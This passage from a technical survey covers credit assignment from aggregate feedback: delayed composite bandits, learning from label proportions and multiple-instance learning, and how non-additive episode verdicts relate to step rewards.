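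Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that independent random delays can't pile losses up in this way. Garg and Akash also allow losses to pile up, but in their setting the delay only adds to the regret. For the delay to do more than that, the losses in a pile must also be correlated. A sum of ten independent rewards from the same arm is as informative about the arm's average as the ten separate rewards, but a sum of ten copies of one loss is only as informative as a single copy.

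A shop can often avoid the problem by giving each advertisement its own discount code. In *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues study a similar case where M users see each advertisement and reply after different delays, and the learner knows which advertisement each reply is for. Their regret bound per user is of order $\sqrt{(N+D)T\log N}$, so the delay D is again added to the number of arms N.

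### Unknown delays, and delays that react

The wrapper needs to know D. In medicine, for example, nobody may know how long a treatment's effects last, and a guess that is too low removes the guarantee. In *Adaptive Algorithms for Multi-armed Bandit with Composite and Anonymous Feedback* (2020), Wang, Wang and Huang avoid the guess by making the blocks grow. For rewards with fixed averages, their algorithm can play an arm for k² rounds the k-th time it picks it. If leakage changes each block's total by at most 5, the error in the arm's average is at most 0.13 after ten blocks (385 rounds) and 0.0015 after a hundred (338,350 rounds). This error shrinks faster than the random noise, so an unknown delay eventually stops mattering. The regret is of order

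$$\sum_{i}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}+\text{a constant},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much worse arm i is than the best one. The constant depends on the delays but not on T. It could be large, which would matter to a learner with few rounds.

Wang and colleagues also consider an adversary that fixes the size of each reward in advance but decides how to spread it over time after watching the learner. Random block lengths no longer help, because this adversary sees when a block has started. Blocks of growing length still give regret of order $(D+\sqrt{N\log N})\,T^{2/3}$.

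The power 2/3 comes from a trade-off in block length. Suppose the learner plays blocks of b rounds. It makes T/b decisions, each of which affects b rounds, so the standard regret becomes $b\sqrt{NT/b}=\sqrt{bNT}$. Leakage adds at most D to the regret per block, or DT/b in total. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. For fixed N and D, the two balance when b is about $T^{1/3}$, and both are then of order $T^{2/3}$. At this rate, the learner needs eight times as many rounds to halve its average regret, compared with four times at the usual rate of $\sqrt T$.

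Wang and colleagues left open whether $T^{2/3}$ was necessary. In *Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Delayed Feedback* (2022), Wan, Sun and Zhang prove that it is, with a lower bound of order $N^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors. In their construction, the best arm's loss is lower than the others' by a small ε, and all the losses drift up and down together. The adversary can postpone part of each loss by one round, and it chooses how much so that the learner sees the same number whichever arm it plays. Each play of the best arm can shrink the postponed amount by up to ε. When little is left, the adversary has to start showing the lower loss. Playing the other arms then builds the amount up again until the adversary can switch back. Only these switches give the learner any information, and the drift makes them hard to notice. If ε is 0.01, the learner has to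 play the best arm at least 23 times between one switch to the lower loss and the next.

Wan and colleagues also let the losses depend on the learner's earlier actions, which makes it less obvious what regret should mean. In one of their examples, rounds come in pairs. In the first round of a pair, the good arm has a loss of 0 and the bad arm a loss of 1, but the learner doesn't see this loss until the second round, when it is added to that round's loss. In the second round, both arms have a loss of 1 if the learner has just played the good arm, and 0 if it has just played the bad one. The learner therefore sees 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, whichever arms it plays, and can't find out which arm is good.

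The usual definition of regret compares each choice with the best arm while holding the learner's earlier choices fixed. By that measure, every learner in the example has regret of about a quarter of a point per round, even though always playing the good arm would also have given a loss of 1 per pair. *Policy regret* instead compares the learner's total loss with the total it would have had if it had played one arm from the start. If losses depend only on the present action and the last m actions, using blocks of about $(T/N)^{1/3}$ rounds keeps policy regret to order $\max(m,D)\,N^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The learner can set this length without knowing D, but the guarantee applies only once the blocks are longer than both m and D.

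### One total for several choices at once

Rewards can also mix within a single round. Suppose the shop runs a campaign on five channels, chooses one of four advertisements for each, and sees only total sales. This is a *combinatorial bandit*, where the learner picks k out of d items in each round (here 5 out of 20) and sees the sum of their losses. Another example is a computer that sends a packet through a network and measures only the round-trip time, not the delay on each link.

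If the learner sees the loss of every chosen item, the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{kdT}$. For a learner that sees only the total loss, *Regret in Online Combinatorial Optimization* (2012) gave an upper bound of about $k^{3/2}\sqrt{dT}$ and a lower bound of $k\sqrt{dT}$, and conjectured that the lower bound was tight. *Tight Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization* (Cohen, Hazan and Koren, 2017) shows that the upper bound is tight, up to logarithmic factors. Seeing only the total therefore multiplies the regret by $k$. In the campaign, the factor in front of $\sqrt T$ rises from 10 to 50, so the shop needs 25 times as many rounds to reach the same average regret. If the shop instead ignored the structure and treated each of the 1,024 possible campaigns as a separate arm, the factor would be about 160.

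In the proof, the learner faces k separate bandit problems and sees only the sum of the k losses. This is an episode with H = k steps and a single state, so the bound becomes $H^2\sqrt{AK}$, the same worst case as for totals with adversarial losses. In both cases, the extra regret comes from noise that all the losses in a round share. The learner can't subtract this noise because every possible choice contains exactly k items.

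However, this noise can arise without a real adversary. Cohen, Hazan and Koren draw it independently in each round from one fixed distribution. For example, a public holiday that raises sales on all five channels at once can make the total this noisy.

### What carries over to episodes

Blocks are still useful when a score covers several episodes and the learner can treat a whole policy as one arm. An operator who gets only a monthly satisfaction figure for a software agent could run each version for several months, ignore the first month after each change, and compare the versions. This works for a handful of versions if each episode starts afresh, but it won't find the best of the enormous number of policies that a 100-step episode allows.

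Delays within an episode matter less, because the total is the same as long as every reward arrives before the episode ends. Only rewards that arrive after the end, such as a customer's complaint a week later, can be counted in the wrong episode's score.

An agent usually can't repeat an action within an episode to measure its effect more accurately, because the action may change the project, while a bandit arm stays the same after a hundred plays. For example, an agent that has deleted a function can't delete it again. The deletion also changes the value of every later edit, whereas in the bandit models with mixed rewards, one advertisement's sales don't depend on which advertisements follow it. Wan and colleagues come closest to episodes by letting the last m actions affect the loss, but they still compare the learner with one that plays a single arm forever, and an agent that only opened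 files would never fix a bug.

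## What does supervised learning from bag labels show about learning from episode scores?

In the problems so far, the learner's own actions determine which scores it gets. Supervised learning removes that complication: someone hands the learner a fixed set of labelled examples, and it has to predict the labels of new ones. Sometimes each label covers a whole group of items, called a *bag*, although the learner sees every item in it, much as it sees every step of an episode. If the k items in a bag have hidden labels $y_1,\dots,y_k$, each 0 or 1, the bag's label is usually one of

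$$\alpha=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k y_i\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max(y_1,\dots,y_k).$$

In *learning from label proportions*, the learner sees the share α of positive items. Multiplying it by k gives the sum of the item labels, so this is the counterpart of an episode total. In *multiple-instance learning*, it sees only whether any item is positive, which is closer to a pass or fail verdict. (An overseer who fails an episode for any single bad step gives labels of this kind, with a bad step as the positive item.)

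A learner can aim to predict the labels of new bags or the labels of single items. Credit assignment requires predicting item labels, but many of the positive results on learning from bags apply only to predicting bag labels.

### Matching the shares

Quadrianto, Smola and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating Labels from Label Proportions*, start from the average of each bag. Suppose one bag of emails is 80 per cent spam and averages 9 links per message, and another is 20 per cent spam and averages 6. If spam has the same average a in both bags, and ordinary mail the same average b, then

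$$0.8a+0.2b=9,\qquad 0.2a+0.8b=6,$$

so a = 10 and b = 5. The learner can build a classifier from such averages without seeing a single labelled message. If the two bags had the same share of spam, though, the two equations would have the same left-hand side, and no number of such bags would separate a from b.

A more general method is to pick the classifier whose predicted label shares come closest to the given ones. Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014), in *On Learning from Label Proportions*, show that the number of bags this method needs to predict shares well grows only with the logarithm of the bag size. For a tolerance of 0.1, increasing the bag size from 10 items to 1,000 raises the main term of their bound by about 65 per cent.

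But a classifier can predict the share of positives in every bag correctly and still mislabel every item. If every bag is exactly half positive, swapping all the labels leaves the shares unchanged. Fewer mistakes are possible when bags are purer. Yu and colleagues prove that in a bag of ten with nine positives, a classifier that predicts the exact share makes at most two mistakes, which happens when it picks the wrong item as the negative one. *Learning from Majority Label* (2025) similarly finds, in experiments with bags labeled only with their most common class, that item labels are easier to learn when the majority is larger.

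Random bags help too. *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers bags of independent items and assumes that some available classifier makes no mistakes. A classifier that gets 5 per cent of items wrong makes an odd number of mistakes in about 33 per cent of ten-item bags, and its predicted share is wrong in those bags because an odd number of mistakes can't cancel out. The fully swapped classifier also fails, because it predicts the right share only when exactly five of the ten items are positive. Even if half of all items are positive, that happens in only about a quarter of random bags. Matching shares therefore produces a good item classifier, and the number of bags needed again grows only logarithmically with k.

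Li and colleagues show that without the assumption of a perfect classifier, matching exact shares can need more bags than any polynomial in k, and minimising the squared difference between shares can leave the learner clearly worse than the best available classifier.

### A label for every item

Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, get around this by turning each share into a label for every item in the bag. They assume that the items are independent draws from one population, in which a proportion p is positive. The bag's sum kα consists of the item's own label and k − 1 others, which add (k − 1)p on average. Subtracting that average gives the *debiased item label*:

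$$\tilde y=k\alpha-(k-1)p.$$

For an item with features $x_j$, the other items' labels have nothing to do with $x_j$, so

$$\mathbb E[\tilde y\mid x_j]=\mathbb E[y_j\mid x_j]+(k-1)p-(k-1)p=\mathbb E[y_j\mid x_j].$$

With k = 10, p = 0.3 and a bag whose share of positives is 0.4, the label is 4 − 2.7 = 1.3. All ten items get this label, although six of them are negative and no true label can exceed 1. The label is right only on average over many bags. A positive item comes in bags with 3.7 positives on average, so its debiased label averages 1, while a negative item comes in bags with 2.7, so its label averages 0. Using the raw share as the label would give averages of 0.37 and 0.27. The formula multiplies the share by ten and subtracts 2.7, which widens the difference between these averages from 0.1 to 1 and shifts them to the true labels.

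The learner can train on these labels with almost any loss function. The loss for a yes-or-no label y is always linear in y, since it equals 1 − y times the loss for a negative label plus y times the loss for a positive one. Setting y to 1.3 weights the positive-label loss by 1.3 and the negative-label loss by −0.3.

The price is noise. The debiased label has a variance of

$$kp(1-p),$$

which is 2.1 in the example, compared with 0.21 for a true label, and 21 for bags of a hundred. (Rare positives make this less painful: with p = 0.01, the variance for bags of ten is only about 0.1.)

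Each item's label is the bag's sum minus what the other items add on average. Policy-gradient methods treat actions in much the same way. They scale the adjustment for every action in an episode by the episode's total minus a *baseline*, typically an estimate of the policy's average total, so all the actions share one multiplier just as the ten items share 1.3. An error in the baseline does less harm than an error in p. The probabilities of the actions in a state always sum to 1, so adding a constant to every total doesn't change the average adjustment, and a poor baseline only adds noise. An error in p makes the labels themselves wrong, so using 0.25 instead of 0.3 makes every label in the example too high by 0.45.

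### What one bag label is worth

Averaging the debiased losses within a bag doesn't remove much of the noise, since all k items share the same error. Applebaum, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions*, reduce it by *centring*. If f(x) is the amount by which an item's loss changes when its label goes from 0 to 1, the part of their loss that uses the bag's label is

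$$(\alpha-p)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}f(x_i)-k\,\mathbb E[f(x)]\Big).$$

The rest is an average over the population, which the learner can estimate from unlabelled items and the overall share of positives. Without the subtraction in the second bracket, the sum would be roughly k times the average of f, and the variance of the product would grow with k. The subtraction reduces the bracket to size $\sqrt k$. Since α − p is of size $1/\sqrt k$, the bag size cancels in the product.

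The learner's excess error over the best available classifier then falls like $1/\sqrt m$ for m bags. With labels for all n = mk items, it would fall like $1/\sqrt n$. One bag label therefore teaches the learner about as much as one item label, so 1,000 bags of ten, which hold 10,000 items, are roughly as useful as 1,000 labelled items. Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, had already reached this rate for squared error, where the bound for the 2023 method needs about k times as many bags. They also show that this rate is essentially the best possible, because even when the learner only has to decide which of two candidate functions gives the true label probabilities, some problems require a number of bags that doesn't shrink as the bags get larger.

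Advertising motivates much of this work. Advertisers want to predict single purchases, but some web browsers protect privacy by reporting only how many purchases came from a group of clicks. Applebaum and colleagues also cover items graded from 0 to c − 1 when the learner sees only the sum of the grades, which is closer to an episode whose steps vary in worth. In that case, their bound on the excess error grows with c².

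### Learning from "at least one"

*Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) describes the drug design problem for which Dietterich and colleagues introduced multiple-instance learning in 1997. A molecule can take several shapes, and it binds to a target if at least one of them fits. An experiment shows whether the molecule binds but not in which shape, so the molecule is a bag and its shapes are the items.

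If the items in a bag are independent, Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, reduce the problem to ordinary learning with some wrong labels. The learner can take one item from each bag and give it the bag's label. A positive item always gets the right label this way, because it makes its whole bag positive. A negative item gets the wrong one whenever some other item in the bag is positive, which happens with probability

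$$1-(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

If 5 per cent of items are positive and bags have ten items, a negative item gets a positive label 37 per cent of the time. A positive item always gets one, so the learner can still tell the two kinds apart. With bags of a hundred, the figure for negative items rises to 99.4 per cent, and very few labels are informative. According to Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012), every problem known to be efficiently learnable from correct labels is also known to be efficiently learnable with this one-sided noise, so the reduction applies to many problems. *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* extends the positive results for item labels to a more general model of how bags arise, and finds in tests on 55 data sets that standard supervised methods can rank both items and bags well.

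For dependent items, Sabato and Tishby prove that learning to label *bags* needs only slightly more data as the bags grow. They measure the richness of a set of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. If the item classifiers have VC dimension d and bags have at most r items, the VC dimension for bags is at most

$$\max\{16,\ 2d\log_2(2er)\}.$$

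With d = 10, that is 115 for bags of ten and 248 for bags of a thousand. Larger bags give classifiers more items on which to differ, but the number of distinct ways to label all the items grows only polynomially with the number of items. Because the item labels determine the bag labels, the number of ways to label the bags can't be larger.

None of this gives the learner the item labels. Sabato and Tishby point out that if every bag contains one positive and one negative item, every bag is positive and the learner can never tell which item is which. Training for bag accuracy causes a milder version of this problem even when the data are good enough to learn the item labels. As *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) explains, a classifier that spots one easy positive item already has the bag right, so training doesn't reward it for learning the hard ones. Many methods also let the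 rest of the bag influence an item's score. *LadderMIL* (2025) gives a necessary condition for learning item labels in that case: information from the rest of the bag must not allow any rule that the item alone couldn't express. *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) still targets bag labels, training a model to read a set of labelled bags and predict the label of a new one.

### Enough data, but no fast way to use it

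A learner can have enough data to determine the right classifier and still have no practical way to find it. For example, a rule might make an item positive if it has at least one feature from an unknown list. With item labels, the learner starts with all features on the list and crosses off every feature that it sees in a negative item. If the items instead come in pairs and the learner knows only that exactly one item in each pair is positive, it doesn't know which item to use for crossing off. Trying both possibilities for n pairs gives $2^n$ combinations.

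*Hardness of Learning Boolean Functions from Label Proportions* (Guruswami and Saket, 2024) shows that finding a rule of this form that fits even 1 per cent of the bags is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely. This holds even when some such rule fits every share without noise and no bag has more than two items. In reasonable time, an algorithm can find a different type of classifier, a weighted sum of features with a threshold, that fits 40 per cent of such bags. *On the Complexity of Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) also shows that some sets of classifiers with modest VC dimension are NP-hard to learn from shares.

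Multiple-instance learning has the same split. Sabato and Tishby cite a 1998 result by Auer and colleagues about learning rectangles, which are rules that label an item positive if each of its measurements lies in a certain range. If the items in a bag can depend on each other in any way, an algorithm that learns rectangles and stays fast as both the bags and the number of measurements grow would also solve a problem that most computer scientists think has no fast solution. But *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017) gives efficient algorithms for labelling future bags of dependent items when a flat boundary separates positive from negative items by some margin.

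These are worst cases, and we can infer little from them about a neural network trained on ordinary data. In experiments on small images, Li and colleagues trained good item classifiers with plain gradient descent. Share matching and a debiased squared loss performed best.

Learning from bag labels is hard mainly because the item labels are missing, not because bags are long. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a learner that gets the label of every item in each list and has to label whole lists correctly. Up to a constant, this learner needs no more labelled lists than an ordinary learner needs labelled items, however long the lists are and however their items depend on each other.

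### Steps are not random items

The debiased label depends on random bags, and real bags are rarely random. Of the 70 data sets in *LLP-Bench* (Brahmbhatt, 2023), a benchmark built from advertising records, 62 group items that share the value of some feature. An episode similarly groups steps that share a task. Suppose episodes have ten steps, and half of an agent's tasks are easy, with 50 per cent of steps good, while half are hard, with 10 per cent good. The overall rate of good steps is then 0.3. The table shows a step's average debiased label if the learner subtracts 9 × 0.3 and if it subtracts nine times the rate for that kind of task.

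| Step | Average total | Label with overall rate | Label with the task's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good step, easy task | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Bad step, easy task | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Good step, hard task | 1.9 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Bad step, hard task | 0.9 | −1.8 | 0 |

Using the overall rate makes a bad step in an easy task look much better than a good step in a hard one, and more data won't correct this. The least-squares method of Efroni and colleagues doesn't require independent steps, because it fits the rewards of all the steps in an episode together. But its model must be able to represent the true rewards, so here it must account for how hard the task is. The debiased label works even if the model is wrong, but it requires the items to be independent.

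A step in an episode can also affect later steps. Suppose that opening the right file is a good step, and that it raises the chance that each of nine later steps is good from 0.3 to 0.4. Its debiased label then averages 1 + 3.6 − 2.7 = 1.9. This overestimates the step's own label by 0.9, but it is better than that label for choosing an action, because the extra 0.9 is a real effect of opening the file. Items in a bag don't affect one another, so the supervised theory treats everything the other items add as noise.

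An agent has one advantage over a supervised learner because it makes its own bags. If it picks at random between two actions in the same state, the difficulty of the task can't influence the pick, so difficulty affects both actions' average totals equally. But the agent's bags also change as it learns. If its share of good steps rises from 30 to 80 per cent and it keeps using p = 0.3, every label in a ten-step episode will be too high by 4.5, so it has to keep estimating p from recent episodes.

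Item errors also matter more when the learner makes new bags. A classifier with all its labels reversed still predicts the correct share of positive items in every half-positive bag, but an agent that used it to choose ten steps would choose ten bad ones and score 0 instead of 10.

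## What if the verdict is not a sum of step rewards?

Least squares and debiased labels both assume that the score is a sum. An episode score G is *additive* if there are step rewards such that, apart from noise,

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)$$

for every possible episode τ. An overseer can test this without knowing any step rewards. Take two beginnings, b and b′, that lead to the same state, and two endings, e and e′, that start from it. If each part contributes a fixed amount, then

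$$G(b,e)+G(b',e')=G(b,e')+G(b',e).$$

Suppose a software agent either leaks a password early on or doesn't, ends up with the same files either way, and then either fixes the bug or doesn't. A reviewer gives a run 1 if the agent fixes the bug without leaking the password, and 0 otherwise. The scores of the clean run with the fix and the leaky run without it add up to 1, while those of the clean run without the fix and the leaky run with it add up to 0. Both pairs contain the same steps, so summing step rewards would give them the same total. No step rewards can therefore reproduce these scores.

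One disaster is enough for that reviewer to judge the whole episode bad. The standard for a proof is stricter, because every step has to be right. Sometimes the order matters, as when an agent runs the tests and then edits the code again. A person watching an episode may judge it mostly by its worst moment or its ending.

### How much of an all-or-nothing verdict a sum can capture

Suppose an episode has $H$ steps and passes only if all of them succeed. Each step succeeds independently with probability $p$. Let $x_h$ be 1 if step $h$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The verdict is the product $y=x_1x_2\cdots x_H$, with variance $p^H(1-p^H)$.

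The best additive fit, in the least-squares sense, gives each step a coefficient equal to the difference in pass rate between episodes where it succeeds and episodes where it fails. If it fails, the episode never passes. If it succeeds, the other steps all succeed with probability $p^{H-1}$, so that is the coefficient. Each $x_h$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the fit has variance $Hp^{2H-2}p(1-p)$, and the share of the verdict's variance that it explains is

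$$\frac{H\,p^{2H-1}(1-p)}{p^H(1-p^H)}=\frac{H\,p^{H-1}(1-p)}{1-p^H}=\frac{P(\text{exactly one failure})}{P(\text{at least one failure})}.$$

With two steps and p = 0.5, the fit predicts 0.75 when both steps succeed, 0.25 when one does and −0.25 when neither does. The true verdicts are 1, 0 and 0. Because the fit is a sum, it subtracts another 0.5 for the second failure, even though the episode has already failed.

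| Steps H | Success rate p | Average failures per episode | Pass rate | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 25% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 35% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 58% |

In long episodes where failures are rare, the share depends almost entirely on $F$, the average number of failures per episode, and is about $F/(e^F-1)$. Additive credit is therefore a fair approximation for an agent that averages well under one failure per episode, since most of its failed episodes contain only one failure.

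The credit can be right even when the share is low. All the coefficients here are positive, so an agent that follows them will try to get every step right, which is the best policy. But the coefficients can be tiny. With ten steps, getting one step right raises the chance of a pass from 0 to 0.2 per cent when p = 0.5, and from 0 to 39 per cent when p = 0.9.

Additive credit can favour the wrong choice when the best choice at one step depends on the choice at another. Suppose two files have to use the same date format. An episode always passes if both files use the new format, passes 60 per cent of the time if both use the old one, and always fails if they differ. If the agent picks the new format for each file independently 30 per cent of the time, episodes pass 30 per cent of the time when a given file uses the new format and 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6) when it uses the old one. Credit for single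 steps then pushes the agent towards using the old format in both files, which passes 60 per cent of the time instead of always. An agent that remembers what it wrote in the first file can match it in the second, and can then discover that starting with the new format is better.

### Maximising the chance of a pass

Chatterji and colleagues do without additive scores. They describe an episode τ by a known vector of d features, φ(τ), and assume that

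$$P(\text{pass}\mid\tau)=\sigma\big(w^\top\phi(\tau)\big),$$

where σ is the sigmoid and the learner doesn't know the weights w. The features can be one indicator for each state, action and time step, or a few facts about the whole episode, such as whether the agent ever leaked a password. The second option covers any of the verdicts above, provided someone has thought of the right feature.

A learner that wants as many passes as possible may need memory even if $w^\top\phi(\tau)$ is a plain sum over steps. Suppose that before the last decision this sum is either +4 or −4, with equal probability, and that the agent is in the same state in both cases. A safe action adds 0, and a gamble adds +3 or −3 with equal probability. The chances of a pass are:

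| Sum so far | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 98% | 87% |
| −4 | 2% | 13% |

An agent should play safe when it is ahead and gamble when it is behind. Remembering the sum so far lets it do this, which raises its pass rate from an average of 50 per cent with either action to 56 per cent.

The algorithm fits w to the past verdicts much as SegBiTS does, and explores by optimism, with an error bar for w and a bonus for rarely tried state–action pairs. It considers policies that use the whole history. Over K episodes the regret is of order

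$$\Big[H\sqrt{(H+S)SA}+H^2+\sqrt{\kappa d}\,\big(d^3+B^{3/2}\big)\Big]\sqrt K,$$

plus a term that doesn't grow with K apart from logarithms. Here B is a known limit on the length of w, the feature vectors have length at most 1, and κ is one divided by the sigmoid's slope at its flattest relevant point, which can grow like $e^B$.

The bound depends strongly on the number of features, d. In an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, one indicator per state, action and time step gives d = 400. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is then no better than failing every episode until after $10^{18}$ episodes. With five features and B = 2, that threshold is about 1.6 million episodes.

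Chatterji and colleagues don't guarantee that a learner can find the optimistic policy in reasonable time. Their second algorithm is efficient in theory but needs more assumptions. The features must be sums over steps, features from different time steps must be orthogonal, and for every direction in feature space, some policy must move a fair distance along it. The learner also devotes episode $t$ purely to exploration with probability $1/t^{1/3}$, which raises the regret to order $K^{2/3}$.

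Planning is feasible there because the policy depends only on the current state and three running sums, rather than the full history. The sums track the predicted score, the error bars and the bonuses for uncertain dynamics. The algorithm rounds each sum to one of about $12H^2\zeta/\varepsilon$ levels, where ζ limits the size of the sums and ε is the allowed planning error. For H = 10 steps, ζ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 12,000 levels per sum, or 1.7 trillion combinations for every state. This is polynomial, and fewer than the $10^{16}$ possible histories, but still too many for practical use.

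Their experiment uses a much simpler method, a standard policy gradient. On a 10 × 15 grid, a 30-step episode passes if the agent spends the last three steps on or next to a goal. In results averaged over 40 runs, the method learned a good policy from 30 sampled episodes per update. The policy had no memory, but this task doesn't need any, because the agent can walk to a goal and stay near it. So a verdict that isn't a sum of step rewards can still be easy to learn from.

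### Grades instead of pass or fail

Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, extend the model to grades from 0 to G − 1. Each grade i has its own unknown weights $w_i$, and

$$P(\text{grade } i\mid\tau)=\frac{\exp\big(w_i^\top\phi(\tau)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(w_j^\top\phi(\tau)\big)}.$$

The learner knows the dynamics and tries to maximise the average grade. The regret bound grows as $\sqrt K$ up to logarithms, multiplied by about $e^{8B}/\lambda$. Even at B = 1, $e^{8B}$ is about 3,000. λ measures how well the episodes so far have tested the least-tested combination of weights, and Elahi and colleagues assume that it stays above zero.

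That assumption can't hold as stated. Adding the same vector to every $w_i$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no data can detect such a shift and λ is always zero. Fixing one grade's weights at zero would remove this ambiguity, but λ would still be zero until the learner had seen enough different episodes. The algorithm also does little to encourage that variety. Its optimistic bonus is the same for every episode, so it can affect which policy looks best only by pushing some predictions up to the maximum grade.

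The practical version searches only memoryless policies, since policies that use the full history take too much computation in long episodes. Elahi and colleagues tested it on an 8 × 8 grid where the agent must collect three coins, reach a goal and avoid a danger cell within 50 steps. The features record the coins, whether the agent ended at the goal or in danger, and its final distance from each. With four or six grades, average reward rose over 6,000 episodes, and replacing some grades with random ones slowed learning. The simulated grader used the same features as the learner, so the tests don't show what happens when a feature is missing.

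### Adding memory to the state

Adding memory to the state can turn the score back into a sum of step rewards, as it did for the bug that needed two edits. The amount of memory needed depends on the verdict. For a proof, one extra bit that records whether any step has failed is enough. The last step then earns 1 if no step has failed, and all other steps earn 0.

| Verdict | What the state has to record | Number of memory values |
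|---|---|---|
| Every step must be right | Whether a step has failed | 2 |
| Points add up, but a disaster cancels them | The points so far, or that a disaster has happened | Possible totals + 1 |
| Ten tasks in a fixed order | How many are complete | 11 |
| Ten tasks in any order | Which ones are complete | 1,024 |
| Average of the worst and last moments, each out of ten | The lowest mark so far | 10 |

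In the worst case, the number of states is multiplied by the number of memory values. When learning from totals, the best long-run regret grows like $\sqrt{SK}$, so the number of episodes needed to reach a given average regret is proportional to S. A score for completing ten tasks in any order may therefore require about 1,000 times as many episodes as an additive score.

A designer can write the memory down as a *reward machine*, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is a small diagram of memory states. Named events move the agent from one memory state to another, and the reward depends on the memory state. If tests must follow the last edit, two memory states are enough. An edit leads to "untested", a successful test run leads to "tested", and submitting a patch earns 1 only from "tested". The designer has to know the rule and be able to detect the events.

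Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, learn the memory from episode scores instead. They treat each episode as an ordered bag and assume that

$$G(\tau)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,m_{t+1}),\qquad m_{t+1}=\delta(m_t,s_t,a_t).$$

Here m is the memory, δ is the rule that updates it, and the learner knows neither δ nor R. It fits both by least squares on the totals, using an LSTM, which is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. The trained model then gives an agent a reward at each step, and the agent uses the current memory as part of its state.

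Early and colleagues tried this on five simulated tasks. In one, an agent gets a reward for time spent in a treasure zone, but only if it has first collected a key from another zone, and its state includes only its position. A model without memory predicted episode totals with a mean squared error of 7.8, compared with 0.39 for the design that did best across the five tasks. A design that predicted the total directly did slightly better, at 0.36. But when the researchers recovered its step rewards by subtracting successive predictions, the error was 0.010, only slightly below the 0.011 of the model without memory. The design that did best across the tasks had a step-reward error of 0.001. Accurate totals are therefore poor evidence of accurate step rewards here, as they were for bags.

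Agents trained with the learned rewards and memory did almost as well as agents that received the true rewards, and in two tasks they did better. Agents that received the true rewards without the memory did poorly. This makes sense because an agent that can't tell whether it has the key doesn't know where to go, however good its rewards are.

In the hardest task, a lunar lander had to spend 50 time steps on its pad and then take off and hover. Agents learned to land with all three LSTM designs, but they reliably learned to hover only with the best one.

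These tests favoured the method. A program calculated the labels, which were exact totals for several thousand episodes per task. Early and colleagues limited the memory to two numbers because they knew two would be enough. They did test robustness by swapping labels between episodes. With one exception, at least 30 per cent of the labels had to be wrong before the best model did as badly as the memoryless model with correct labels. They didn't test the method on human scores.

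The approach also requires that the memory track the episode without affecting it. The model no longer applies if, for example, an overseer gets annoyed and starts to interfere with the agent, because their mood then affects what happens next.

### Do people add up the steps?

Psychologists have found that people looking back on an experience give extra weight to its most intense moment and its end, rather than simply adding up its moments. This is known as the *peak-end rule*. To reduce this effect, *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) showed people pairs of looping videos with no time limit, so they could rewatch every part.

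If ratings do follow this rule, a model with memory can learn it, but it is less clear that an agent should act on it, and Early and colleagues leave the question open. In their example, a holiday planner trained on star ratings could earn more stars by spending the budget on one spectacular day and a good last evening, at the expense of the rest of the holiday.

There is little direct evidence about ratings of agents. In a user study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour whose step rewards had similar totals. They may not have been adding up rewards at all, or they may have been adding up something other than the designer's rewards. The method still performed nearly as well with human ratings as with simulated ones, so the difference did little harm in practice.

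Simulated ratings can't settle whether a verdict is a sum of step rewards. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, a program adds up discounted step rewards (later steps count for less) over as many as 50 steps and sorts the totals into ten equal bands, so apart from the rounding, the ratings are additive by construction.

There is better evidence on preferences. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, asked people to compare pairs of short segments in a grid world. Suppose every move costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two moves towards the goal and two moves away from it both have a total of −2, but most people would presumably prefer the former. Knox and colleagues predict preferences from how far each segment falls short of the best play:

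$$\text{shortfall}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

This is 0 for the two moves towards the goal and 4 for the two moves away, since each wrong move wastes one step and adds another. It predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that matched people's interests better. (Their name for the shortfall is regret, but it applies to one segment and not to a whole learning run.)

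People who judge by the shortfall still add over steps, but they add advantages under the best policy instead of rewards. The two rules predict the same preferences between whole episodes that start in the same state and involve no randomness. They can differ when luck plays a part. Buying a winning lottery ticket, for example, has a high total reward but is still a bad decision. The shortfall rule assumes that people can recognise a good move, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less true of people with less expertise.

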